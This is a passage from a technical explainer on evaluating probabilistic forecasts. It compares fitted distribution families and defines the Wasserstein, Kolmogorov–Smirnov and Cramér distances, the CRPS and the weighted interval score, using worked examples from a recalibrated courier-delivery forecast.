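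Mitchell and colleagues then applied both methods to US GDP growth from 1973 to 2015, using past growth and an index of financial conditions as predictors. For 2008 the skewed-t shows a single peak with a long lower tail, while the interpolated forecast has several peaks. The two versions have similar means and variances throughout, and they imply similar average growth in the worst 5% of cases. A central bank that watches only that last figure would see little difference between the methods. But a reader trying to understand the crisis would see a downturn that might be deep in the skewed-t, and an economy that might settle in one of several distinct states in the interpolated forecast.

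It is less clear how far to trust the extra peaks. They are weaker in forecasts made without hindsight. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) builds forecasts in the same way for several countries, also finds several peaks, and attributes them to the interpolation method. Mitchell and colleagues checked for false peaks and found that the risk vanished in samples of more than 50 observations, but their simulations had no predictors, which made the test easier. *Mixing it up* (2024), a study of inflation forecasts, points to the opposite risk, that a standard curve fitted to the quantiles misses real peaks. An analyst who fits the skewed-t first rules out extra peaks before looking at the data.

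The usual procedure also treats the tail parameter, the degrees of freedom, inconsistently. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025) prove in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* that if the extreme quantiles are linear functions of the predictors and the distribution is a skewed-t, the degrees of freedom must be the same on every date. The procedure estimates a new value for each date, so changes in that parameter between forecasts are poor evidence that the tails have changed.

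### Four curves for the same wind forecasts

EMOS, which replaces an ensemble with a fitted curve, makes it possible to see how much the choice of family matters when everyone starts from the same ensemble. Baran, Szokol and Szabó (2020), in *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model*, compared four families for wind speed: a normal curve cut off at zero, a log-normal, an extreme-value distribution, and an extreme-value distribution cut off at zero. They used an 8-member ensemble for the western United States (27,481 forecasts), an 11-member ensemble for ten Hungarian cities (3,150) and the 50-member European Centre ensemble for Germany (83,220). The average CRPS, in metres per second, was as follows (lower is better):

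| | United States | Hungary | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.353 | 0.803 | 1.263 |
| Truncated normal | 1.114 | 0.738 | 1.045 |
| Log-normal | 1.114 | 0.741 | 1.037 |
| Extreme-value | 1.100 | 0.737 | 1.034 |
| Truncated extreme-value | 1.099 | 0.736 | 1.031 |

On average, any of the four curves improves on the raw ensemble by 8% to 19%, and the best and worst curves differ by less than 1.5%. The choice of curve has little effect on this average, but it can change the width of the forecast distribution. In Germany, the central 96% interval was on average 6.39 m/s wide with the truncated normal and 8.22 m/s wide with the extreme-value distribution. If an analyst fitted the truncated normal to one forecast and the extreme-value distribution to another, much of the apparent widening could come from the curves.

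The PIT histograms differ too. For the American forecasts, the histograms of both extreme-value versions were almost flat, while those of the truncated normal and log-normal showed a slight hump and some bias. For the German forecasts, none of the four histograms was flat. The tails of the truncated normal were a little too light and those of the ordinary extreme-value distribution too heavy.

A fourth data set covered 1,059 stations in Europe and Asia over four years, with about 1.6 million forecasts at each of 15 lead times. The ordinary extreme-value distribution had the best CRPS and an almost perfectly flat PIT histogram, and its truncated version had the second-best CRPS. But the ordinary version also gave negative wind speeds an average probability of about 2.5%. In one forecast out of a hundred, that probability exceeded 28% to 33%, depending on the lead time. Baran and colleagues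 therefore recommend the truncated version, despite its slightly worse score. The ordinary version had a good average score and a flat histogram even though it gave probability to impossible wind speeds, and its fitted location, scale and shape would not make this obvious.

The choice of distribution family sometimes makes little difference. In *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts*, Phipps, Lerch and colleagues (2020) got almost identical results for wind power with a truncated normal and a gamma distribution.

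### The case for fitting a curve anyway

Standard curves are most useful when data are scarce. Forty years of quarterly GDP figures give 160 observations, of which one or two fall in the lowest 1%. A 50-member ensemble, taken literally, gives zero probability to anything above its highest member. A fitted curve extends the distribution smoothly into tails where there are few or no data. Adrian and colleagues assume a standard form (a power law) only for the outer 10% on each side and let its exponent vary with the predictors, which gives them smooth tails without forcing one family on the whole distribution. Mitchell and colleagues interpolate between quantiles but still use normal curves beyond the outermost ones. Their method worked better with 19 quantiles than with 99 because estimates far into the tails were noisy.

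Another advantage is that the numbers are easier to interpret. Pic and colleagues defend simple scores by arguing that a better squared error means a better forecast of the mean, whereas a better CRPS does not show what improved.

These are good reasons to use a standard curve when building a forecast, but much weaker reasons to use one when comparing forecasts that already exist. If the courier issues a skewed-t distribution, that curve is the forecast, and comparing it with the baseline as a whole distribution hides nothing. A fitted curve can hide a difference when it replaces a forecast that was issued in another form. An analyst who has to make this replacement should at least compare each fitted curve with the original forecast. If those differences are as large as the difference between the two fitted curves, the comparison may reflect the fitting more than the recalibration.

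## What does the Wasserstein distance measure, and how is it calculated?

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If one forecast puts all its probability on day 10 and another puts all of it on day 13, the Wasserstein distance between them is 3 days. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) describes it as roughly the minimal effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other.

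The Wasserstein distance can be calculated without fitting a curve or choosing bins, so it also works for ensembles. When a correction adds 0.1 days to each of the five simulated deliveries, the distance is 0.1 days, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the bins.

### The cheapest way to move probability

A *transport plan* specifies how much probability to move from each value x in one distribution to each value y in the other. Each unit of probability moved from x to y adds |x − y|ᵖ to the plan's total, where the analyst chooses p, usually 1 or 2. The p-Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the smallest total that any plan can achieve. Taking the root puts the distance in the same unit as the outcome.

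When the outcome is a single number, there is no need to search through the plans, because one that keeps the probability in order is always optimal. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) prove this in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* by uncrossing paths. Suppose a plan moves some probability from day 9 to day 12 and an equal amount from day 10 to day 11. These paths cross, and their lengths are 3 and 1. Sending day 9 to day 11 and day 10 to day 12 instead gives two paths of length 2. The total distance is still 4, but the total squared distance falls from 10 to 8. For any p of 1 or more, uncrossing two such paths never increases the sum of their lengths, each raised to the power p.

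The cheapest plan therefore sends each quantile of F to the same quantile of G, and the distance is

W_p(F, G) = (∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|ᵖ du)^(1/p).

For p = 1 this is the average gap between matching quantiles. It also equals the area between the two CDFs,

W₁(F, G) = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

because both integrals measure the same region, one in horizontal slices and the other in vertical ones. The region's height is a probability and its width is in days, so its area is in days. This is the area that Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg proposed for engineering models. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues identify it as the Wasserstein distance with p = 1, though they advise against it for ranking forecasts.

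### Calculating the distance between two ensembles

For two ensembles of equal size, the calculation takes three steps.

1. Sort each ensemble.
2. Pair the smallest member of one with the smallest of the other, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.
3. Average the absolute gaps to get W₁. For W₂, average the squared gaps and take the square root.

Here are the five simulated deliveries from before, with a corrected version that has the same mean:

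| Rank | Original (days) | Corrected (days) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.4 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 9.7 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 10.1 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 12.1 | +0.6 |

The absolute gaps add up to 1.6, so W₁ = 1.6/5 = 0.32 days. The squared gaps add up to 0.66, so W₂ = √0.132 = 0.36 days. The members have to be sorted before they are paired. If the analyst had paired the original members with the corrected ones in the unsorted order 9.7, 12.1, 9.4, 10.1 and 9.5, the average gap would have been 1.20 days.

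The members of two ensembles of different sizes can't be paired one to one, but each ensemble still has a quantile function, which rises in steps. Chen, King and Yu (2026), in *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*, evaluate both functions on a fine grid of probabilities and average the gaps between them. *Data-Space Validation of High-Dimensional Models by Comparing Sample Quantiles* (2024) also uses estimated quantiles, and advises checking that there are enough of them for a reliable result.

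The area formula is easier to use when a recalibration map has only reweighted an ensemble's members. In the delivery example, the map R changes the CDF's heights at the first four of the five original members from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.146, 0.526, 0.714 and 0.841. Multiplying the size of each change by the distance to the next member and adding the results gives a W₁ of 0.16 days.

### The delivery example

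The baseline's u-quantile is mᵢ + Φ⁻¹(u), and the recalibrated forecast's is mᵢ − 1 − ln(1 − u), where mᵢ is the forecast mean. The average absolute gap between them is 0.314 days, or about seven and a half hours.

The two CDFs cross 0.74 days before mᵢ and 1.25 days after it, which divides the area between them into three parts. Recalibration moves the earliest 23% of the probability later (an area of 0.102 days), the next 66% earlier (0.157 days) and the latest 11% later (0.055 days). The movements in the two directions cancel, so the mean stays the same.

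Sauerberg (2026), in *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons*, turns this cancelling into a formula:

W₁ = |difference of means| + 2 × min(P, N),

where P is the area in which one CDF is higher and N is the area in which the other is. If the curves never cross, the smaller area is zero and W₁ is just the difference of means. For the courier, the difference of means is zero and both areas are 0.157.

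Sauerberg applies the formula to ages at death, where the mean is life expectancy. In 2019, American and Czech men differed by only 0.27 years in life expectancy but by 2.63 years in W₁, because Czech men had higher survival up to age 71 and American men had higher survival after it. Such a large gap between the two measures is uncommon. In 69,188 comparisons between countries, the survival curves crossed 59.8% of the time, but W₁ averaged 3.69 years, only 0.118 years more than the average difference in life expectancy. A recalibration that mainly removes a bias would likewise have a W₁ close to the change in the mean.

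W₁ also limits how much some users' expected costs can differ between two forecasts. If a customer's costs change by at most €10 for each day that the arrival time changes, the expected costs under the two delivery forecasts can differ by at most €10 × 0.314 = €3.14. This limit does not apply to the €100 penalty for parcels more than two days late, because that cost jumps at a single moment.

Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recalibrated forecast to the baseline, W₁ depends on the forecast as well as on the recalibration map. Substituting p = F(x) in the area formula gives

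W₁ = ∫₀¹ |R(p) − p| / f(F⁻¹(p)) dp,

where f is the baseline density. A given correction to the probabilities therefore counts for more where the baseline is thinly spread. Making the courier's forecasts and errors ten times as wide would raise W₁ to 3.1 days.

### Splitting the distance into location, size and shape

The square of W₂ splits exactly into a difference of means, a difference of standard deviations and a remainder. To see this, write each quantile function as its mean plus a centred part, F⁻¹(u) = μ_F + a(u) and G⁻¹(u) = μ_G + b(u). Both a and b integrate to zero, so the cross terms with the means vanish and

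W₂² = (μ_F − μ_G)² + ∫ (a(u) − b(u))² du.

The integral of a² is the variance σ_F², and that of b² is σ_G². Let ρ be the correlation of the two quantile functions, ρ = ∫ a(u) b(u) du / (σ_F σ_G). Then the remaining integral is σ_F² + σ_G² − 2ρσ_Fσ_G, and completing the square gives

W₂² = (μ_F − μ_G)² + (σ_F − σ_G)² + 2σ_Fσ_G(1 − ρ).

Irpino and Verde (2011), in *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables*, call the three terms location, size and shape. They interpret ρ using a quantile–quantile plot, which shows the quantiles of one distribution against those of the other. If the points fall on a straight line, ρ is 1 and the distributions differ only in mean and width. This is true of any two normal forecasts. Comparing means and variances covers the location and size terms but leaves out the shape term.

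In the delivery example, the location and size terms are both zero. The correlation is

ρ = ∫₀¹ Φ⁻¹(u) (−1 − ln(1 − u)) du ≈ 0.903,

so W₂² = 2 × (1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.194 and W₂ ≈ 0.44 days. All of it comes from the shape term. For the two five-member ensembles, the squared distance of 0.132 consists of 0.045 for size and 0.087 for shape.

Because both quantile functions increase, ρ can't be negative and is usually near 1, so a correlation of 0.903 does not necessarily mean close agreement. Chen and colleagues compared ten families of curves with hourly wind speeds recorded at a tower in Colorado from 2010 to 2020. Every ρ was between 0.966 and 0.9996. With the means removed, W₂ ranged from 0.10 to 1.09, while the observed speeds had a standard deviation of 3.47. Small departures of ρ from 1 can therefore matter, and the shape term is easier to judge than ρ.

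The terms of the split are in squared units, so a location term of 0.09 days² corresponds to a difference of 0.3 days between the means. The square roots of the terms do not add up to W₂, so it is best to report the terms as shares of W₂².

### Splitting the distance into shift and dispersion

*Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) splits W₁ itself into shift and dispersion components, so both stay in the unit of the outcome. The decomposition compares the two forecasts' central intervals at every level of coverage from 0 to 100%.

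In the delivery example, the central 50% interval runs from −0.67 to 0.67 days in the baseline and from −0.71 to 0.39 days in the recalibrated forecast. The lower end moves 0.04 days earlier and the upper end 0.29 days earlier. Both ends share a movement of 0.04 days, which counts as shift and adds up to 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 days. The remaining 0.25 days is the change in the interval's width, which Resin and colleagues call dispersion. If the ends move in opposite directions, they share no movement, and all of it counts as dispersion.

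Averaging over all levels of coverage, and halving because each interval has two ends, gives four components that add up to W₁. They separate shifts up from shifts down, and widening from narrowing. For the courier they are:

| Change from baseline to recalibrated forecast | Days |
|---|---|
| Shift to later arrival | 0.104 |
| Shift to earlier arrival | 0.100 |
| Narrower intervals | 0.107 |
| Wider intervals | 0.003 |
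| Total (W₁) | 0.314 |

Recalibration shifts the inner intervals earlier and the outer ones later, as expected when a symmetric forecast becomes lopsided. It also narrows every central interval up to a coverage of about 98%. The variances are equal despite this narrowing because a few very late arrivals offset it.

As a symmetric example, Resin and colleagues compare a uniform distribution between −1.6 and 1.6 with a standard normal. The uniform has a standard deviation of 0.92, so by that measure it is slightly narrower. But its central intervals are wider than the normal's up to a coverage of about 80%, and narrower beyond that because it has no tails. The wider intervals contribute 0.065 to the W₁ of 0.128 and the narrower ones contribute 0.063, so neither distribution is simply more dispersed.

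When a forecast changes in a simpler way, one component makes up most of the W₁ distance. Resin and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that varied the ranges of future inflation to which people assigned probabilities. Moving the ranges up by 12 percentage points produced a W₁ distance of about 2.0 points between the average forecasts, of which 1.6 was an upward shift. Making the ranges four times as wide produced a distance of about 5.1 points, of which 4.7 was added dispersion.

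This decomposition has no component for shape. Resin and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in skewness can appear as opposing shifts or as dispersion, with no clear rule. Sauerberg applies both splits to England and Wales and Iceland in 1849, which had almost the same life expectancy but a W₁ of 6.20 years. Iceland had far more deaths in early childhood and lower mortality from mid-life onward. In the shift-dispersion split, dispersion accounts for 96% of W₁. In the split of W₂², size accounts for 46% and shape for 54%, so more than half of the squared distance would remain even if the two distributions had the same standard deviation.

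### Why a larger p gives the tails more weight

Moving probability by ten days counts ten times as much as moving it by one day when p = 1, and a hundred times as much when p = 2. Large gaps between quantiles usually occur in the tails, so the tails count for more as p rises. In the delivery example, the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of the probability together account for about 11% of W₁ and about 37% of W₂².

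The effect is stronger for the earlier mixture, in which 1% of a standard normal forecast was replaced with a normal ten times as wide. W₁ between the original forecast and the mixture is only 0.07. W₂ is at least 0.41, because the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.41 and the size term alone contributes that much. For heavy-tailed forecasts, W₂ can be infinite. For example, halving the width of a Student t forecast with two degrees of freedom gives a W₁ of 0.71 and an infinite W₂.

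As p goes to infinity, the distance becomes the largest gap between matching quantiles. For the courier's forecasts, that gap has no upper bound.

Resin and colleagues prove that, for two symmetric distributions, the share of the distance that comes from dispersion never falls as p rises. The share can fall for asymmetric distributions, though Resin and colleagues describe such cases as rare in practice.

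W₁ is usually better for reporting how far recalibration moved a forecast, because it is easier to interpret and depends less on tails that the forecaster knows little about. W₂ is useful for separating changes in the forecast's shape from changes in its location and size.

### How the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance differs

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest vertical gap between two CDFs. In the delivery example it is 0.159. This gap occurs at one day early, where the baseline CDF is 0.159 and the recalibrated CDF is still zero. The rest of the two curves could change a lot without affecting the distance, as long as no gap exceeded 0.159.

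Ramdas and colleagues describe the Wasserstein distance as measuring "horizontal" discrepancies. Suppose a correction changes only the latest of the five simulated deliveries, from 11.5 to 11.6 days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.2, because one member in five has moved, and W₁ is 0.02 days. If the correction moves that delivery to day 30 instead, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is still 0.2, but W₁ is 3.7 days.

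The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between a continuous baseline and its recalibrated version is the largest value of |R(p) − p|, so it depends only on the recalibration map R, not on how wide the forecast is.

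## How does the CRPS score a forecast, and what distance belongs to it?

The Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances compare two forecasts with each other. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares a single forecast with the value that occurred. For a forecast with CDF F and an outcome y, it is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 0 when x is below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. This step is the CDF of a forecast that put all its probability on the right value. Such a forecast scores 0, and lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the CRPS as the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued variables. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it with a minus sign, so that higher is better,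 but note that forecasters typically use it the other way round.

### Scoring a small ensemble by hand

Take the five simulated deliveries again (9.2, 9.6, 10.1, 10.4 and 11.5 days), and let the parcel arrive on day 11.0. Both the forecast CDF and the step are flat between these values, so the integral is a sum of rectangles:

| Days | Forecast CDF | Step | Squared gap | Squared gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
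| 9.2 to 9.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| 9.6 to 10.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.080 |
| 10.1 to 10.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.108 |
| 10.4 to 11.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.384 |
| 11.0 to 11.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.020 |

The CRPS is the total, 0.608 days.

If the forecast has a finite mean, the same score is also

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The five members are on average 1.04 days from the outcome. The average distance between two members, over all 25 ordered pairs (including each member with itself), is 0.864 days. The score is therefore 1.04 − 0.432 = 0.608 again. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, use this formula for ensembles, along with an equivalent one that sorts the members first and is much faster for large ensembles. Their software also has exact formulas for many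 standard curves, including the normal and the exponential.

If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, two draws from it never differ, so the CRPS equals the absolute error. A forecast of "day 10" would score 1.0 for this parcel. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS can therefore compare single-value forecasts directly with probabilistic ones.

The CRPS subtracts half the average distance between two draws from the forecast so that forecasters do not gain by hiding their uncertainty. Without this term, the score would be E|X − y|, which is the Wasserstein distance W₁ between the forecast and the outcome. In the delivery example, a firm that reported the true distribution would then score 1.00 days on average, and a firm that reported only its median would do better, at 0.69. With the term included, the true distribution scores 0.50 and the median still scores 0.69.

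Resin and colleagues split the CRPS into two parts. The first is the score the forecast would have received if the outcome had been the forecast's median, which reflects only the forecast's spread. The second is the rest of the score, which reflects how far the outcome was from the median. For the ensemble above, 0.188 of the 0.608 comes from spread and 0.420 from the outcome's distance from the median.

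One parcel is not enough to show which of two forecasts is better. The corrected ensemble from the Wasserstein example (9.4, 9.5, 9.7, 10.1 and 12.1 days) scores 0.80 for an arrival on day 11.0, worse than the original's 0.61, but 0.22 for an arrival on day 9.5, better than the original's 0.35. Forecasters therefore average the CRPS over many cases.

### Adding up thresholds or quantiles

F(x) is the forecast probability that the parcel arrives by day x. The squared difference between this probability and the outcome (1 if the parcel arrived by day x, 0 if not) is the *Brier score*, the measure Vogel and colleagues used for rain. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible day x.

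According to Gneiting and Raftery, the Brier score gives equal weight to every cost-loss ratio, and the CRPS gives equal weight to every ratio and every deadline. The courier's choice about the express service involved only one deadline, two days after mᵢ, and one ratio, 0.04, so a forecast with a better CRPS could still be worse for that decision.

The CRPS is also an integral over quantiles. If q is the forecast's τ-quantile, the *quantile loss* is

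QS_τ = 2 × (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (q − y),

and the CRPS is the integral of QS_τ over τ from 0 to 1. For the 90% quantile, each day by which the parcel arrives after q costs 1.8, and each day by which it arrives before q costs 0.2.

The factor of 2 often causes confusion. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) includes it, while *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) omits it. Without the 2, the loss integrates to half the CRPS. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged this smaller loss over 99 percentiles, so its scores are about half the corresponding CRPS values.

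### Why the true distribution has the best expected score

Let the outcome Y have the true distribution H, and fix a threshold x. The outcome is at most x with probability H(x), so the expected squared gap at x is

H(x)(F(x) − 1)² + (1 − H(x))F(x)² = (F(x) − H(x))² + H(x)(1 − H(x)).

Integrating both sides over x gives

E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx + ∫ H(x)(1 − H(x)) dx.

The last integral does not depend on the forecast. Setting F = H makes the other integral zero, so the last one must be the expected CRPS of the true distribution itself. The integral of (F − H)² is the *Cramér distance* between F and H, which Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call the integrated quadratic distance. In words:

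expected CRPS of F = expected CRPS of the true distribution + Cramér distance between F and the true distribution.

The Cramér distance is never negative, and it is zero only if the two CDFs are the same. CDFs are continuous from the right, so two that differ at one point also differ over an interval to its right. The true distribution is therefore the only forecast with the best expected score, which makes the CRPS strictly proper.

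The argument requires the true distribution to have a finite mean, but not a finite variance. Without a finite mean, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, so the expected score cannot rank them.

### The delivery example

In the delivery example, the recalibrated forecast is the true distribution. A draw from the baseline is on average 1.090 days from the actual arrival, and half the average distance between two draws from the baseline is 1/√π = 0.564 days. The baseline's expected CRPS is therefore 1.090 − 0.564 = 0.526 days. For the recalibrated forecast, the corresponding distances are 1 and 0.5 days, so its expected CRPS is 0.500 days.

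The gap of 0.026 days, or about 38 minutes, is the Cramér distance between the two forecasts. Recalibration improves the expected CRPS by 5%, although the means and variances do not change. The expected CRPS is then 0.500, and the firm could not lower it further without learning more about each parcel.

The improvement is unevenly spread over the parcels:

| Arrival time | CRPS of baseline | CRPS of recalibrated forecast |
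|---|---|---|
| mᵢ − 1 | 0.602 | 0.500 |
| mᵢ − 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.213 |
| mᵢ | 0.234 | 0.236 |
| mᵢ + 1 | 0.602 | 0.771 |
| mᵢ + 2 | 1.453 | 1.600 |
| mᵢ + 3 | 2.437 | 2.537 |

The recalibrated forecast scores better on the 63% of parcels that arrive before about mᵢ, and worse on all later ones. It scores worse on a parcel that is three days late, although it gives that arrival time about four times as much density as the baseline does. Both forecasts are on average about three days away from that arrival time, but the CRPS subtracts 0.564 for the baseline and only 0.500 for the recalibrated forecast. The recalibrated forecast would score better on this parcel under the logarithmic score, which depends only on the density at the outcome. An analyst who compared the CRPS only on late parcels would choose the wrong forecast, because the true distribution is guaranteed to score best only on average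 over all outcomes.

Squaring also gives less weight to small gaps between the CDFs, which are typical of the tails. The region beyond 1.25 days late accounts for about 17% of W₁ between the two forecasts, but only about 4% of their Cramér distance.

### How the Cramér distance behaves

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also write the Cramér distance between F and G as

E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′| − ½ E|Y − Y′|,

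where X and X′ are draws from F, and Y and Y′ are draws from G. It compares the typical distance between the forecasts with the typical distances within each of them. If G puts all its probability on the outcome, the formula becomes the CRPS.

Swapping F and G does not change the CRPS divergence, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the delivery example was 0.42 in one direction and infinite in the other. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, a proper score has a symmetric divergence only if it is a *kernel score*. Kernel scores have the same form as the CRPS but may replace |x − y| with another suitable measure of how far apart two values are.

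For two normal distributions the three averages have simple formulas. With d for the absolute difference between the means and s = √(σ_F² + σ_G²), Resin and colleagues give the Cramér distance as

2s φ(d/s) + d(2Φ(d/s) − 1) − (σ_F + σ_G)/√π,

where φ and Φ are the density and CDF of the standard normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 1 day, a shift of half a day gives a distance of 0.070 days, and a shift of a full day gives 0.271. Doubling a small shift nearly quadruples the distance, because the gaps between the CDFs are squared. W₁ would simply be 0.5 and 1 day. So although the Cramér distance is also in days, it does not tell the courier how far the forecast moved.

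The Cramér distance breaks the triangle inequality, because the distances for two half-day shifts add up to 0.140, less than the 0.271 for the full-day shift. Its square root satisfies the inequality and is a metric, as Waghmare and Ziegel note.

Changing the unit from days to hours multiplies both the CRPS and the Cramér distance by 24. For the same reason, cases with large errors dominate an average CRPS. If the courier averages over two-day local deliveries and forty-day sea shipments, the average may barely reflect how good the local forecasts are. Bracher and colleagues defend this property for epidemics, where forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should count more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur.

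### A weak response to changes in spread

Doubling the standard deviation of a normal forecast from 1 day to 2 gives a W₁ of 0.80 days, and so does shifting the original forecast by 0.80 days. But the Cramér distance is about 0.09 for the doubling and 0.18 for the shift.

Resin and colleagues prove a general version of this for normal distributions. When they split each distance into shift and dispersion, the share due to dispersion is never larger in the Cramér distance than in W₁. Exceptions exist for other shapes but appear to be rare.

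The difference also appears in an inflation survey that Resin and colleagues reanalysed. Moving the answer ranges down by 12 percentage points made people's average forecast lower and wider. Dispersion made up 60% of W₁ between the old and new forecasts, but only 35% of the Cramér distance. An analyst would therefore report mainly a change in spread using W₁, but mainly a shift using the Cramér distance.

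Resin and colleagues also compared 29 climate models with observed monthly maximum temperatures for European summers. The models' distributions were consistently too wide. This excess width made up a substantial part of W₁ for some models but was largely negligible in the Cramér distance, so one model, HadCM3, ranked considerably worse by W₁ than by the Cramér distance.

Recalibration may therefore correct a clear error in the spread but hardly change the average CRPS. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, the forecasters who stated a standard deviation of 3/4 or 5/4 instead of 1 had clearly U-shaped or hump-shaped PIT histograms. Yet the closed formula gives Cramér distances from the truth of only 0.010 and 0.008, against an expected CRPS of 0.564 for the true distribution. Perfect recalibration would thus lower the expected CRPS by less than 2% in either case.

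### Forecasts issued as quantiles, and other relatives of the CRPS

Many forecasters publish only a few quantiles. Teams contributing to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of epidemic forecasts for the United States, reported 23 of them: the median and the ends of 11 central intervals. Bracher and colleagues explain how to score such forecasts, starting with a single interval. For a central interval from l to u with coverage 1 − α, the *interval score* is

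(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

The courier's central 80% interval runs from day 8.72 to day 11.28. If the parcel arrives on day 12, the interval score is the width of 2.56 plus 10 times the miss of 0.72, or about 9.8. An arrival inside the interval would score 2.56.

The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ) / (K + ½),

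where ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval. With these weights, the WIS equals the average quantile loss (including the factor of 2) over the 2K + 1 reported quantiles. It therefore approximates the CRPS when the quantiles are numerous and evenly spaced. If the forecaster reports only a median, it is the absolute error.

The Hub's quantiles are not quite evenly spaced, because they include extra ones at 1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99%. For the courier's normal forecast and a parcel two days late, the WIS from these 23 quantiles is 1.28, while the CRPS is 1.45, so it isn't safe to compare one forecast's WIS with another's CRPS. The choice of score affects rankings less when every forecast reports the same quantiles. Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the two scores across 26 models from the 2016/17 US influenza season.

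The WIS is the sum of a term for the width of the intervals and penalties for outcomes that were higher or lower than forecast. Bracher and colleagues used this split to compare two statistical influenza models, KCDE and SARIMA. The two models' intervals were about equally wide, but SARIMA had larger penalties for misses, so its average WIS was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for KCDE.

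Like the CRPS, the WIS depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome. In another example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast of a count has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and a second has mean 80 and standard deviation 27. The count turns out to be 190. The first forecast gets the better logarithmic score because its heavier tail makes 190 slightly more probable. The second gets the better (lower) WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the count were the number of hospital beds needed, the second forecast would have led to somewhat better preparation, since its 95% quantile is 128 beds, compared with 118 for the first. Bracher and colleagues add that the logarithmic score may be more suitable when a single badly misguided forecast would have serious consequences.

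*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) points out that the usual WIS weights are used because they make the score resemble the CRPS, not because they reflect any public health decision. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses these weights, with the same 11 intervals, to score epidemic forecasts.

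To emphasize some outcomes over others, users can weight the squared gap in the CRPS by threshold, or the quantile loss by probability level. The *energy score* extends the CRPS to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as temperature and wind speed, by replacing |X − y| and |X − X′| with distances between points in several dimensions.

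## Can a distance between forecasts show which one is better?

Whether recalibration improved a forecast depends on the outcomes, and not just on how far the forecast moved. The CRPS makes the relationship exact. Let F be the baseline CDF, G the recalibrated CDF and H the true CDF of the outcome. Each forecast's expected CRPS is the true distribution's own score plus the forecast's Cramér distance to the truth, so subtracting one from the other leaves

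expected gain = Cramér distance(F, H) − Cramér distance(G, H).

In *Distributional regression*, Dombry and Zaoui (2024) use the term "excess risk" for the average Cramér distance between a forecast and the truth. Recalibration helps if it lowers the excess risk. The formula for excess risk does not include the distance between F and G.

### The same change can help or harm

Expanding the squares in that formula brings the distance between the two forecasts back in, along with a second term:

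expected gain = Cramér distance(F, G) + 2 ∫ (F(x) − G(x)) (G(x) − H(x)) dx.

If the recalibrated forecast is the true distribution, then G = H, the integral is zero, and the gain equals the distance between the forecasts. If the baseline is the true distribution, the gain is minus that distance. If the true distribution is an equal mixture of the two, the gain is zero.

In the delivery example, the recalibrated forecast is the true distribution, so the firm gains the full 0.026 days. Now suppose the courier changes its routes after the recalibration map has been estimated. Parcels are now never more than a day late, but a few arrive several days early. The new errors mirror the old ones, with the same mean of 0 and variance of 1. The firm keeps using the old map.

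| Days | Errors skewed late, as in the record | Errors skewed early |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ between the two forecasts | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Cramér distance between the two forecasts | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Cramér distance, baseline to truth | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Cramér distance, recalibrated forecast to truth | 0 | 0.083 |
| Expected CRPS, baseline | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Expected CRPS, recalibrated forecast | 0.500 | 0.583 |

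The baseline is symmetric, so it is equally far from both true distributions. The recalibrated forecast has its long tail on the wrong side. It assigns a 13.5% probability to delays of more than a day, which no longer happen, and zero probability to arrivals more than two days early, which now make up 5% of all arrivals. Recalibration now raises the expected CRPS by 11%, although both distances between the forecasts are the same as when it helped.

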